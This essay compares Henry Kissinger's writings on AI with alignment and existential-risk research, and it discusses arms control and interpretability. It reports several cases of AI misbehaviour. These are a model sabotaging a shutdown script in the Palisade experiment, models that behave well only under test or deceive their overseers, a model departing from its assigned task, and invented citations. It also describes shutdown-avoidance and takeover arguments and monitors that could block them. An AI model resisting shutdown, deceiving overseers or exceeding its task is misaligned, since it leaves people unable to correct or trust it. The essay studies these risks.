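# Henry Kissinger on AI risk compared with the AI alignment and existential-risk communities

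## Kissinger's writing on AI and the two communities he is compared with

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was a German-born American historian and diplomat who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He received the Nobel Peace Prize and wrote twenty-two books, two of them about artificial intelligence (AI).

From 2018 until his death, Kissinger warned that AI endangered human understanding, peace between great powers, and what he called world order, the shared rules and balance of power that keep relations between states stable. Two other groups had worried about AI for longer. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. Other people study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Unlike Kissinger, both groups start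 by asking whether a very capable machine will do what humans want.

### How Kissinger came to AI

Kissinger became interested in AI almost by accident, according to *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his June 2018 essay for The Atlantic. At a conference on transatlantic issues three years earlier, he nearly skipped the session on AI. The speaker described a program that had taught itself Go by playing against itself and would soon challenge international champions. Kissinger stayed and began to wonder how machines that gain knowledge through their own processes would affect history. He asked whether humanity might meet the fate of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

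The sources give different dates for this talk. The essay points to mid-2015, but Bove (2023), in the Fortune article *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, places it at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. Bove relies on TIME's 2021 interview *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, which adds that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded Kissinger to attend the talk.

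The earlier date looks more likely. DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) lists artificial intelligence among the topics of the June 2015 Bilderberg meeting, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* names both Kissinger and Schmidt among that year's guests. A year later, Bilderberg Meetings (2016) issued a topic list that included "technological innovation" but had no separate item on AI. The Go program, AlphaGo, had already beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so a speaker that June is unlikely to have described its big matches as still to come.

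Kissinger's interest in computers predated his writing on AI. His biographer, Niall Ferguson, recalls in the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* that in January 1968 Kissinger wrote a paper for the politician Nelson Rockefeller on how computers could help officials overwhelmed by information. As national security adviser, he then tried to get one for his own use, but the CIA turned him down.

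Kissinger was a beginner on how AI works, though, and admitted it. Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. In a 2025 talk at the Nixon Library, reported in Losey's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, Schmidt said he also introduced Kissinger to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who lead two of the main AI companies. Kissinger asked to try Amodei's latest models, and Amodei told him to come up with a question. He asked for a new religion that would spread rapidly, and according to Schmidt, the answer showed him how powerful the technology was.

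### The works and their authors

Kissinger wrote only the 2018 essay by himself. Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, joined him for the next four pieces. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote the arms control essay with him. Kissinger wrote the last book, *Genesis* (2024), with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer, and its title page adds "with Eleanor Runde".

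| Date | Work | Co-authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018 | *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic) | none | Machines whose reasoning humans cannot follow |
| August 2019 | *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic) | Schmidt, Huttenlocher | How AI may unsettle society and nuclear strategy |
| November 2021 | *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (The Wall Street Journal) | Schmidt, Huttenlocher | Human reason beside machine reason |
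| November 2021 | *The Age of AI* (book) | Schmidt, Huttenlocher | AI in knowledge, politics and war |
| February 2023 | *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal) | Schmidt, Huttenlocher | Generative AI and human knowledge |
| October 2023 | *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs) | Allison | Talks between the United States and China |
| November 2024 | *Genesis* (book) | Mundie, Schmidt | How humans should live with superior machines |

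Kissinger's own account to TIME gives some indication of how much he contributed to *The Age of AI*. He said that the seminars were at first only arguments, that he and Schmidt then brought in Huttenlocher "because he's technically so competent", and that the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year. He also said that he had studied AI for only four years, compared with most of a lifetime on war and diplomacy.

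Kissinger's share of *Genesis* is harder to judge, because he died on 29 November 2023 and the book came out almost a year later. Losey reports that Schmidt said at the Nixon Library that Kissinger led the writing and editing and finished the last chapter the week before he died. In the memorial note at the front of *Genesis*, his surviving coauthors write that he worked on the book to the end and that they completed it at his request. The two statements are compatible, since Kissinger could have finished the last chapter while other work on the book remained. But both come from his coauthors, and Schmidt was promoting the book when he spoke. Ferguson, a biographer who knew Kissinger's prose well, judges by style. He hears the two technologists in the promises of wealth and well-being, and Kissinger in the recurring warnings and in the conclusion, but style cannot show who drafted a given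 page.

The 2018 essay is the best available check on which ideas in the later co-written texts are Kissinger's own. If a later text repeats a worry from that essay, or from his decades of writing on nuclear weapons, it is fairly safe to credit the worry to him. A technical claim about how models work probably came from someone else. Most other ideas are best credited to Kissinger and his co-authors together.

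### What alignment researchers worry about

The Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) quotes Schmidt as saying that until Kissinger arrived "none of us were talking about the impact" of AI on governance, society and identity. That may be true of the people Schmidt worked with, but others had written about the impact of advanced AI decades earlier. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the discussion back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute devoted to safe advanced AI in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before Kissinger heard his first talk on the subject.

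In this literature, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is, in Bostrom's words, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

The alignment problem is how to get such a system to pursue the intended aim. Attempts can fail in three ways, and Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine, with a small addition, illustrates all three.

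The owner may give the machine the wrong goal. For example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would turn the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. It would be doing what the owner asked, without any malfunction. Fixing the instruction is harder than it looks. If the owner asked for exactly one million clips and then a shutdown, the machine could never be completely certain of its count, so it would have a reason to keep counting and to convert the planet into counting equipment.

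Even if the owner picks a sensible goal, the machine may learn a different one. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into its code. Suppose the owner rewards the machine for filling customers' orders, and every customer in training wants more clips. A machine that pursues "more clips" then gets the same score as one that pursues "fill the orders", and nobody can tell the two apart until the orders stop and the first keeps making clips.

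Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training will tend to produce such surprises. They compare training to evolution, which favoured creatures that survive and reproduce but produced ones that crave ice cream. Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, run clever tests and make changes. This reply weakens the analogy, but the problem remains because engineers can correct only the errors that their tests reveal.

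The last failure is that the machine seeks resources and resists shutdown. A machine built to make paperclips can make more of them with more steel and computing power, and it can't make any if it is switched off. The same holds if the goal is to fill orders or cure cancer. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being malicious or afraid of death, just as a chess engine defends its queen because doing so helps it win.

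An off switch does not obviously solve this. Burden et al. describe a result by Soares and colleagues about a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine's goals put too low a value on shutdown, it resists, and if they put too high a value on it, the machine has a reason to make its overseers press the button. If the designers balance the two so that the machine is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever things turn out less than very well. Resistance to shutdown would also make the other failures permanent, whereas an owner who can still stop the machine can correct a bad goal. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

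### The existential-risk argument

The argument that AI could end humanity builds on those failures and adds claims about power. Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that superintelligence is feasible, because companies are trying to build it, AI can speed up AI research, and no law of physics limits intelligence to the level of human brains. They then argue that nobody knows how to give such a system the intended goals with present methods. Intelligence would not produce good goals by itself; Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Humans would be useless to a system with alien goals, or in its way, and it would win the conflict because it would think faster and devise weapons nobody had foreseen. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's techniques, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

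Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, is less fatalistic in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blames the practice of building machines to pursue a fixed objective, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what humans want, which gives them a reason to accept correction.

Kraus grants that the case is serious but denies that it is proved. He argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheap models that monitor more capable ones, could block many routes to a takeover. Visible accidents might also alarm governments well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Much depends on whether there is a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares assume there is, but Kraus finds that they do not clearly explain why. Without such a break,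 each generation of AI could help make the next one safe.

Alignment research does not depend on any of this. A researcher can spend years on chatbots that flatter their users and never consider extinction. People who study existential risk also work on pandemics and nuclear war, and solving the alignment problem would not end their concern with AI. Burden et al. define a system as aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or all of humanity, so a machine that acts on a dictator's values is aligned.

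### Disagreement inside the two communities

Views vary within both communities, and some members have changed theirs. Yudkowsky set up his institute to build a benevolent superintelligence. By 2022 he was writing that survival was "unattainable". He and Soares now want governments to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence.

The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a different challenge, accepting that the danger is grave but arguing that many of his colleagues have misidentified its source. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that the main danger is "the power conferred by the machines", whether humans or runaway machines wield it. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but armies and open-source developers will set different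 limits. Guardrails are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made one openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Nielsen's example draws on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, the possibility that some undiscovered technology is cheap, easy to make and able to destroy civilisation. Superintelligence would speed up the discovery of any such technology.

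Nielsen does not deny that machines might escape control, but he thinks the emphasis on that scenario has done harm by leading people who find it implausible to dismiss the whole risk, and by drawing those who take it seriously into alignment work, which makes AI easier to sell. His main example of such work is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety-minded researchers developed the method, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped set off the race to build stronger systems.

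The first half of this argument, that a catastrophe does not require a disobedient machine, is hard to dispute. The charge against alignment research is weaker. It assumes that the race would have been much slower without that research, and one product launch is thin evidence for that. Good governance of AI would also be of little use if the machines could not be controlled, and Nielsen accepts that control may well be helpful as a secondary goal. He thinks the best reply to his argument is that institutions have usually caught up with dangerous inventions and this time would have superintelligence to help them, but he doubts that they will have long enough. Asked what people should do instead of alignment work, he answers "I wish I knew", though he leans towards building up governance and defences outside the AI companies.

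## The 2018 and 2023 essays on machines that humans cannot understand

In his first essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger argued that the printing press let people search for knowledge through observation and reason instead of religious doctrine, and that the modern world order grew out of the Age of Reason that followed. His main fear was that AI would end that age by making people depend on answers that nobody could explain. He took the argument further with Schmidt and Huttenlocher in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

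### The argument of 2018

Kissinger thought the internet had already weakened the habits that the Enlightenment depended on. People look up what they need at the moment and rarely ask what it means, while politicians face so many small pressure groups that they have no time to reflect. He thought AI would go further because it could produce knowledge as well as retrieve it. His example was AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of chess. After a few hours of playing against itself, it played at a level that had taken humans 1,500 years to reach.

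Kissinger worried that AI might produce results nobody intended, and that it might change how people think and what they value even while doing what they asked. He wrote that people used to play Go partly to learn strategies they could apply elsewhere in life, whereas AI played only to win, and that this changed the nature of the game. He also wondered whether children should learn their values by talking to "untethered algorithms".

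His last concern, and the closest to the essay's title, was that AI might reach the intended goal but be unable to explain how. Kissinger imagined a driverless car that has to kill either a grandparent or a child. He thought its truthful explanation would be "I don't know" or "You would not understand". Kissinger wrote that every civilisation has had some way to explain the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the nineteenth century and ideology in the twentieth. A society that relied on unexplained answers might have no such way to explain the world.

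Kissinger described what the machines do as "unprecedented memorization and computation" rather than thinking. He feared that people would mistake this for thought, imitate it or simply accept its results, and lose the ability to think for themselves. His practical proposals were modest. He wanted AI developers to ask themselves the questions he had raised, and the US government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

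### Tay, Go and the alignment problem

Kissinger comes closest to alignment research when he writes about unintended results. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its designers wanted friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl, but within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Kissinger acknowledged that some technologists blamed poor design, but he thought Tay failed because it lacked the context to determine what "friendly" or "reasonable" meant. He doubted that programmers could fix this by adding an instruction to behave ethically, since whole academic disciplines exist because people disagree about what that means. He also asked, as alignment researchers do, whether humans could catch and correct a program that was going wrong, or whether slight deviations would "cascade into catastrophic departures".

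Kissinger regarded AI turning on its creators as science fiction and thought a machine was more likely to misinterpret its instructions. Many alignment researchers worry instead about a machine that understands its instructions but pursues something else. In Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts two AIs that could look identical from the outside, one whose algorithm amounts to "do the thing" and one whose algorithm is closer to "trick the humans into thinking I'm doing the thing".

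It matters who is right because better models should fix a lack of context but will not fix a wrong goal. Today's chatbots handle words like "friendly" far better than Tay did. Greater ability may make a wrong goal more dangerous, because a machine that understands its overseers well can also work out what they hope to see. Kissinger's diagnosis fits only one of the three alignment failures, the case where the owner's instruction leaves out something important. It does not cover goals that a machine picks up in training, or resistance to shutdown.

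Kissinger also made the larger claim that ordinary automation deals with means, whereas AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives". This would put him nearer to the existential-risk writers if it were true, but his own example contradicts it. Later in the essay he writes that AI, when it plays Go, "knows only one purpose: to win". Its programmers chose that purpose, and the program chose only the moves, including some that no human had thought of.

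A weaker version of the claim holds up better. A machine with a fixed goal can still choose its own intermediate steps, and training can leave it with a goal that nobody picked. Neither idea requires a machine to choose its own ends, and both are central to the alignment argument. Kissinger came close to these ideas when he asked whether a "single-minded insistence on prevailing" characterises all AI, but he left the question open. Bostrom had already given a partial answer with his instrumental convergence thesis, which applies to almost any goal.

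### Knowledge without understanding

By 2023 anyone with a browser could talk to a machine of the kind Kissinger had worried about. In that year's essay, he and his co-authors compare this technology with the science that followed the printing press. Enlightenment thinkers built up knowledge slowly, "with each step testable and teachable", so understanding grew with it. A language model absorbs billions of items of text and produces an answer, but not even its makers can say exactly which sources or patterns the answer came from. Kissinger and his co-authors conclude that "highly complex AI furthers human knowledge but not human understanding".

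They were not hostile to the technology, and in the same passage they predict that AI combined with human reason will discover more than human reason alone. But they worried that people would trust AI's answers more than they should because the answers were fluent. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it listed plausible articles in plausible outlets. One title was real but had the wrong date, and the rest were made up. Most users would have found these errors harder to notice than Kissinger would.

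The essay also partly addresses the alignment problem. Kissinger and his co-authors write that trust in AI requires accurate and safe machines, "alignment of AI aims with human goals", and accountability for the people in charge. They note that most earlier thinking assumed human purposes and machine strategies would agree, and ask what happens if that assumption is wrong and one side comes to regard the other's purposes as malicious. In 2018 Kissinger had treated that possibility as the less likely danger.

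The 2023 essay moves less toward the concerns of alignment researchers than it appears to. Those researchers had spent two decades on the possibility that human and machine purposes would diverge, but Kissinger and his co-authors mention none of that work. After asking what happens if the technology "cannot be completely controlled", they discuss fake pictures and videos that people never learn to disbelieve. They also warn that machines used in government could "control rather than amplify our humanity", but they never describe a system that resists correction.

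They also offer no method for aligning AI systems. They note that developers use human feedback to contain ChatGPT's inappropriate answers, and that this is hard. Their own remedies are aimed at people. Schools should teach students to deal responsibly with machines, and users should practice questioning answers methodically. Societies should decide which questions to keep for human thought, and should limit their reliance on machines through "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement". These measures would help against invented references, but would do much less against a system that concealed its aims, since it could give good answers to everyone who questioned it.

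The remedies make more sense as a response to a problem that alignment would not solve. Even if every AI system did exactly what its users intended, doctors might stop questioning the software that reads their scans because it was nearly always right. Future leaders might learn negotiation from machines and lose the ability to tell their own judgement from what the machines had taught them. Kissinger and his co-authors write that problems of human conduct would remain even with "fully interpretable and accurate" models, and that people who use their brains less may lose some abilities.

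Alignment doesn't remove Kissinger's worry, because people who want a quick answer will mostly ask for one, even from a system that could teach them, and competition within and between societies will push them to. An alignment researcher could reply that a well-aligned system would also serve people's wish to understand, by explaining and teaching. It might, and the essay predicts that AI will make teaching faster and more individual. A society that had grown too dependent on obedient machines could also notice and change course, which would be impossible after a loss of control.

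### An AI-produced proof that people came to understand

The claim about knowledge and understanding was hard to test in 2023. By late 2026, AI models had solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which made it possible to see whether people could understand the solutions.

One good example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would, and used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that the assumption was false by presenting an algorithm that lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. The importance of the result is theoretical, since for a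 million numbers the algorithm saves only about 1% of the steps, before counting enormous overheads. An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm in a session with no human input, and Anthropic then shared it with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are specialists in the field.

They set out to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it. Earlier work had shown how to convert 3SUM into a question about multiplying two tables of numbers, where only some entries of the result matter. Fast multiplication methods split the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones and compute every entry. The main idea of the new algorithm is to skip the branches that feed only unwanted entries. Most known methods would gain little from this, but one based on an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 gains enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities,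 without success.

Others soon simplified the result further. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, report that two researchers working with swarms of AI agents cut the explanation of the key step from about 18 pages to 7. Chan and colleagues then found a different algorithm that avoids matrix multiplication and takes about five pages to explain. As an unplanned benefit, this simpler approach gave them a faster way to decide whether five numbers, or seven, or any larger odd count, add up to a target, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to find. People who understand why something works can often do something new with it, and here that took about six weeks or less.

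The same thing happened in October with the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. After OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, two computer scientists posted simpler versions of the proof within days, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

These cases refute the claim that complex AI inherently fails to add to human understanding. They also show that testing a result is separate from teaching it, although Kissinger and his co-authors had joined the two. An Anthropic model checked the main 3SUM results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. Such a result is fully tested even if no human can follow it. Teaching it took specialists who cared enough to do the work, and there may not be enough of them if machines produce important proofs every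 week. Most people will never follow the 3SUM papers, but most people can't follow modern physics either, and people don't generally think that this ended the Enlightenment.

The 3SUM session also bears on Kissinger's claim that AI sets its own objectives. An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security assumed that a related problem was hard. The model "instead developed this algorithm". This was a departure from the task, but a mild one, since anyone who checks such a construction has reason to check its assumption. The model found a new approach within a project that a human had chosen, which supports only the weaker version of Kissinger's claim.

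### Looking inside the model

A machine's results are easiest to understand in mathematics, because a proof shows why its conclusion is true. A machine's advice about a patient or a border dispute comes with no proof, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. To understand such advice, people need interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings.

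Much of that research concerns neurons, the small units inside a network that switch on for certain patterns and add something to the output. For years most researchers thought that individual neurons served unrelated functions. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Kissinger and his co-authors therefore described the field fairly when they wrote in 2023 that nobody knew how a language model stores and retrieves its knowledge. An OpenAI project that year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

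The researcher who started that project, Nick Cammarata, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and has become much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Only 2–4% remained unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

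Other researchers have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that neurons can describe a model's computations as compactly as the features that researchers train a second model to extract. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

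Being able to read a model's parts is far from understanding the whole. A pseudonymous team, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each word or piece of a word to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that explaining a model's behaviour on familiar text is easier than predicting what it will do in a new situation, and that outsiders don't know whether interpretability methods work on the leading companies' unpublished designs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several standard methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random settings,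 which have learned nothing.

Alignment researchers want these tools mainly to catch a system that only appears to do what its users asked. Early results are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The inner workings of language models are much better understood than when Kissinger and his co-authors wrote. But nobody can yet tell from a leading model's internals why it gave a particular piece of advice, so their description remains largely right for answers that come without proof.

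### How readers received the essays

In a 2018 online discussion, people interested in AI safety disagreed about whether Kissinger's essay that year drew on the field's work. One commenter saw no trace of it. This commenter reasoned that Kissinger must have tried hard to inform himself, so he had either missed the field or decided that its work did not deserve his attention, and either way the field had failed to reach someone with influence. Another thought that he had several of the most important points right and guessed that he had talked to someone like Stuart Russell or Nick Bostrom.

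The essay gives some support to both. Kissinger asks about small deviations and early correction, as the field does, but he names none of its researchers and spends one sentence on the scenario that worries many of them most. The similarity doesn't show whom he had talked to, since a thoughtful reader of the news about Tay could have come up with the same questions alone.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, posted a link to the essay on 1 June 2018, adding only a sentence that noted Kissinger had written about the rise of artificial intelligence. The group evidently thought the essay worth reading, but did not say whether it agreed.

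Scholars in the humanities engaged more closely with the argument. Roger Berkowitz of the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College called the 2023 essay important and gave it a religious reading. In *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), he reads the essay as saying that knowledge is again becoming something humans cannot grasp, as it was when it belonged to God, but now it belongs to "an inhuman and transhuman intelligence".

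The philosopher Yuk Hui was more critical. In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, Hui (2019) argues that the Enlightenment has not ended, because modern technology carries it on. The movement was political as well as intellectual, and European powers spread it with ships and weapons as they colonised the world. In his view, AI continues that process. Kissinger mistakes this continuation for an end, Hui argues, because he overlooks that technology itself embodies reason and is what has become truly universal. Hui is also reminded of Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline, who was one of the subjects of Kissinger's undergraduate thesis. He objects that Kissinger asks for a guiding philosophy without saying which one.

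Hui proposes technodiversity, the idea that different cultures can develop technology according to their own understanding of the world instead of following a single line of progress. He treats the prospect of superintelligence as part of that single line, so his criticism also applies to existential-risk writers, not only to Kissinger.

The objection about philosophy is a good one, since a commission of eminent thinkers would have to start from somebody's values. Hui does less to answer Kissinger's main question. Whether AI ends the Enlightenment or continues it, people may still be unable to follow the reasoning of the machines they rely on. A more diverse technology could be just as opaque. Hui concedes that his alternative "remains to be thought". He treats the essay as an invitation to do that thinking, and closes by quoting Kissinger's warning about starting too late.

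## The 2023 arms control proposal and the calls to halt AI

*The Metamorphosis*, a 2019 Atlantic essay by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and said that attempts to halt it "would cede the future" to people with more courage. They repeated the sentence almost word for word in *The Age of AI* two years later. By 2023 Kissinger wanted the United States and China to agree on limits to AI, but he still rejected proposals to pause or end its development.

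### Whether AI can be stopped

The 2019 essay states this premise without arguing for it. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman attacked it in a review of *The Age of AI* for The American Prospect (Whittaker and Suchman, 2021). They argue that the public can choose whether to adopt AI, and that calling AI inevitable serves companies whose growth projections depend on everyone adopting it. They point out that Schmidt had chaired a national commission that recommended $40 billion of federal investment in AI, and that most of the book's examples came from Google or companies it had bought.

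Schmidt's interests are a good reason to check the claim, but they don't make it false. Whittaker and Suchman argue against it by citing significant victories in campaigns to ban facial recognition and worker surveillance. Those victories show that a democracy can refuse particular uses of AI, but two rival states would find it much harder to refuse a technology that each expects to decide wars. Whittaker and Suchman also dismiss the idea of superhuman AI as a false portrait, so their review doesn't support existential-risk writers either. That dismissal looks much weaker now, given the 3SUM proof.

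Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar of international relations, accepted more of the book. In *Our AI Odyssey*, Nye (2021) agrees that governments would struggle to restrain AI in general because it has so many civilian uses, but he thinks they might still restrain weapons that choose their own targets. He complains that the book offers too few solutions and that nobody knows what AI arms control would look like. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would have more trouble with swarms of drones and still more with the algorithms that guide them.

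Kissinger and his co-authors had described another obstacle to arms control in a 2019 essay. Cold War agreements relied on disclosure, and a missile still deters an enemy who knows about it. A tactic devised by AI may work only if the enemy does not know about it, so a country that described its systems during negotiations would lose the advantage it was bargaining over. The essay concludes that control of such weapons might be "elusive, if not impossible".

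### Kissinger's turn to arms control

Kissinger was already calling for talks between the United States and China on AI by November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Ignatius, in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, reports a talk in which Kissinger described AI as the new frontier of arms control and warned of "a mad race for some catastrophe". He suggested that President Joe Biden tell the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, that the two of them could destroy the world and that neither could gain a one-sided advantage. He said they should therefore begin by agreeing not to fight a high-tech war. Each could then set up a small institution to warn its leader about the dangers and keep in touch with its counterpart. Kissinger thought AI was worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, because nuclear weapons cannot perceive a threat and launch themselves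 in response.

In May 2023 he went further in an interview with The Economist, which Bove (2023) summarised in Fortune. Kissinger said that machines might soon be able to cause pandemics, and that a point where they "can refuse to be shut off" was "now quite reachable". Five years earlier he had treated machines turning on their makers as science fiction. His only argument for changing his mind was that many "genius scientists" believed it and knew more than he did.

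### The proposal of October 2023

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) sets out the plan in full. It begins with a failed 1946 proposal by the United States to hand its atomic bombs to a United Nations authority, which would be the only body allowed to own any. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb three years later. The two countries went on to accumulate more than 60,000 nuclear weapons at their peaks.

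The two rivals accepted limits once neither could attack the other without being destroyed in return. But Kissinger and Allison stress that the rivals had found shared interests before then. The two sides tolerated each other's surveillance, stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere, and worked to keep other countries from getting them. Kissinger and Allison regard these lessons as the best guidance available for AI, though they warn that history "is not a cookbook".

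They name three differences between nuclear weapons and AI. First, governments built the bomb, whereas private companies lead in AI and will give too little weight to national interests. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) goes further, arguing that the leading laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can design regulations. Second, nuclear weapons are physical objects that inspectors can count, while AI is digital and its use is difficult to observe. Third, AI advances too fast for lengthy negotiations.

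Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines "begin to set their own objectives". They said some experts expected this within five years, or by about October 2028. They did not name the experts or say how anyone would recognise when it had happened.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It still did so in 7 of 100 runs when told to allow the shutdown. The model was solving maths problems that people had given it, so it had not set its own objective. Its behaviour fits instrumental convergence better than self-chosen goals, because a model that is switched off cannot finish its task. A deadline tied to machines choosing their own ends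 could therefore come too late for the danger that worries alignment researchers.

In the United States, Kissinger and Allison wanted AI companies to study the human and geopolitical effects of their work, and a national commission to propose mandatory safeguards. These would include monitoring the computing power needed to train advanced models and stress-testing models for extreme risks before release. Testing at that stage would not address a model that was already dangerous inside the company, and it could miss a model that behaved well only when tested. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, an earlier review of *The Age of AI* in Issues in Science and Technology, made a similar objection to licensing AI, comparing AI to Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

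Abroad, they wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately, perhaps around a summit in San Francisco that November, about how each saw the risks and what his country was doing about them. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists would prepare the next round of talks. They modelled this group on Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states discuss security without formally representing their governments. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

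The plan starts in a sensible place, but Kissinger and Allison never say which systems or uses an agreement would forbid, so Nye's complaint still applies. The sequence is also hard to reconcile with their point about speed, because the atomic agency opened twelve years after Hiroshima and, as McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, the world took about 25 years to negotiate and implement a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

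### The proposals Kissinger and Allison rejected

Kissinger and Allison dismiss three other plans in a few lines: Elon Musk's "six-month pause on AI development", Yudkowsky's "proposal to abolish AI", and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global governing body. They write that these plans repeat nuclear-era proposals that failed, because each would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. Their summaries are loose, and their objection does not fit all three plans equally well.

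Musk was one of thousands who signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said this was not a pause on AI development in general, and it called for governments to impose a moratorium only if the laboratories did not act quickly. No state would have had to surrender authority. Even so, no leading laboratory stopped, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

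The closest nuclear precedent is also more encouraging than Kissinger and Allison suggest. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 until the Soviets ended it in September 1961. Two years later the same three countries signed the ban on atmospheric tests that Kissinger and Allison count among the successes of arms control.

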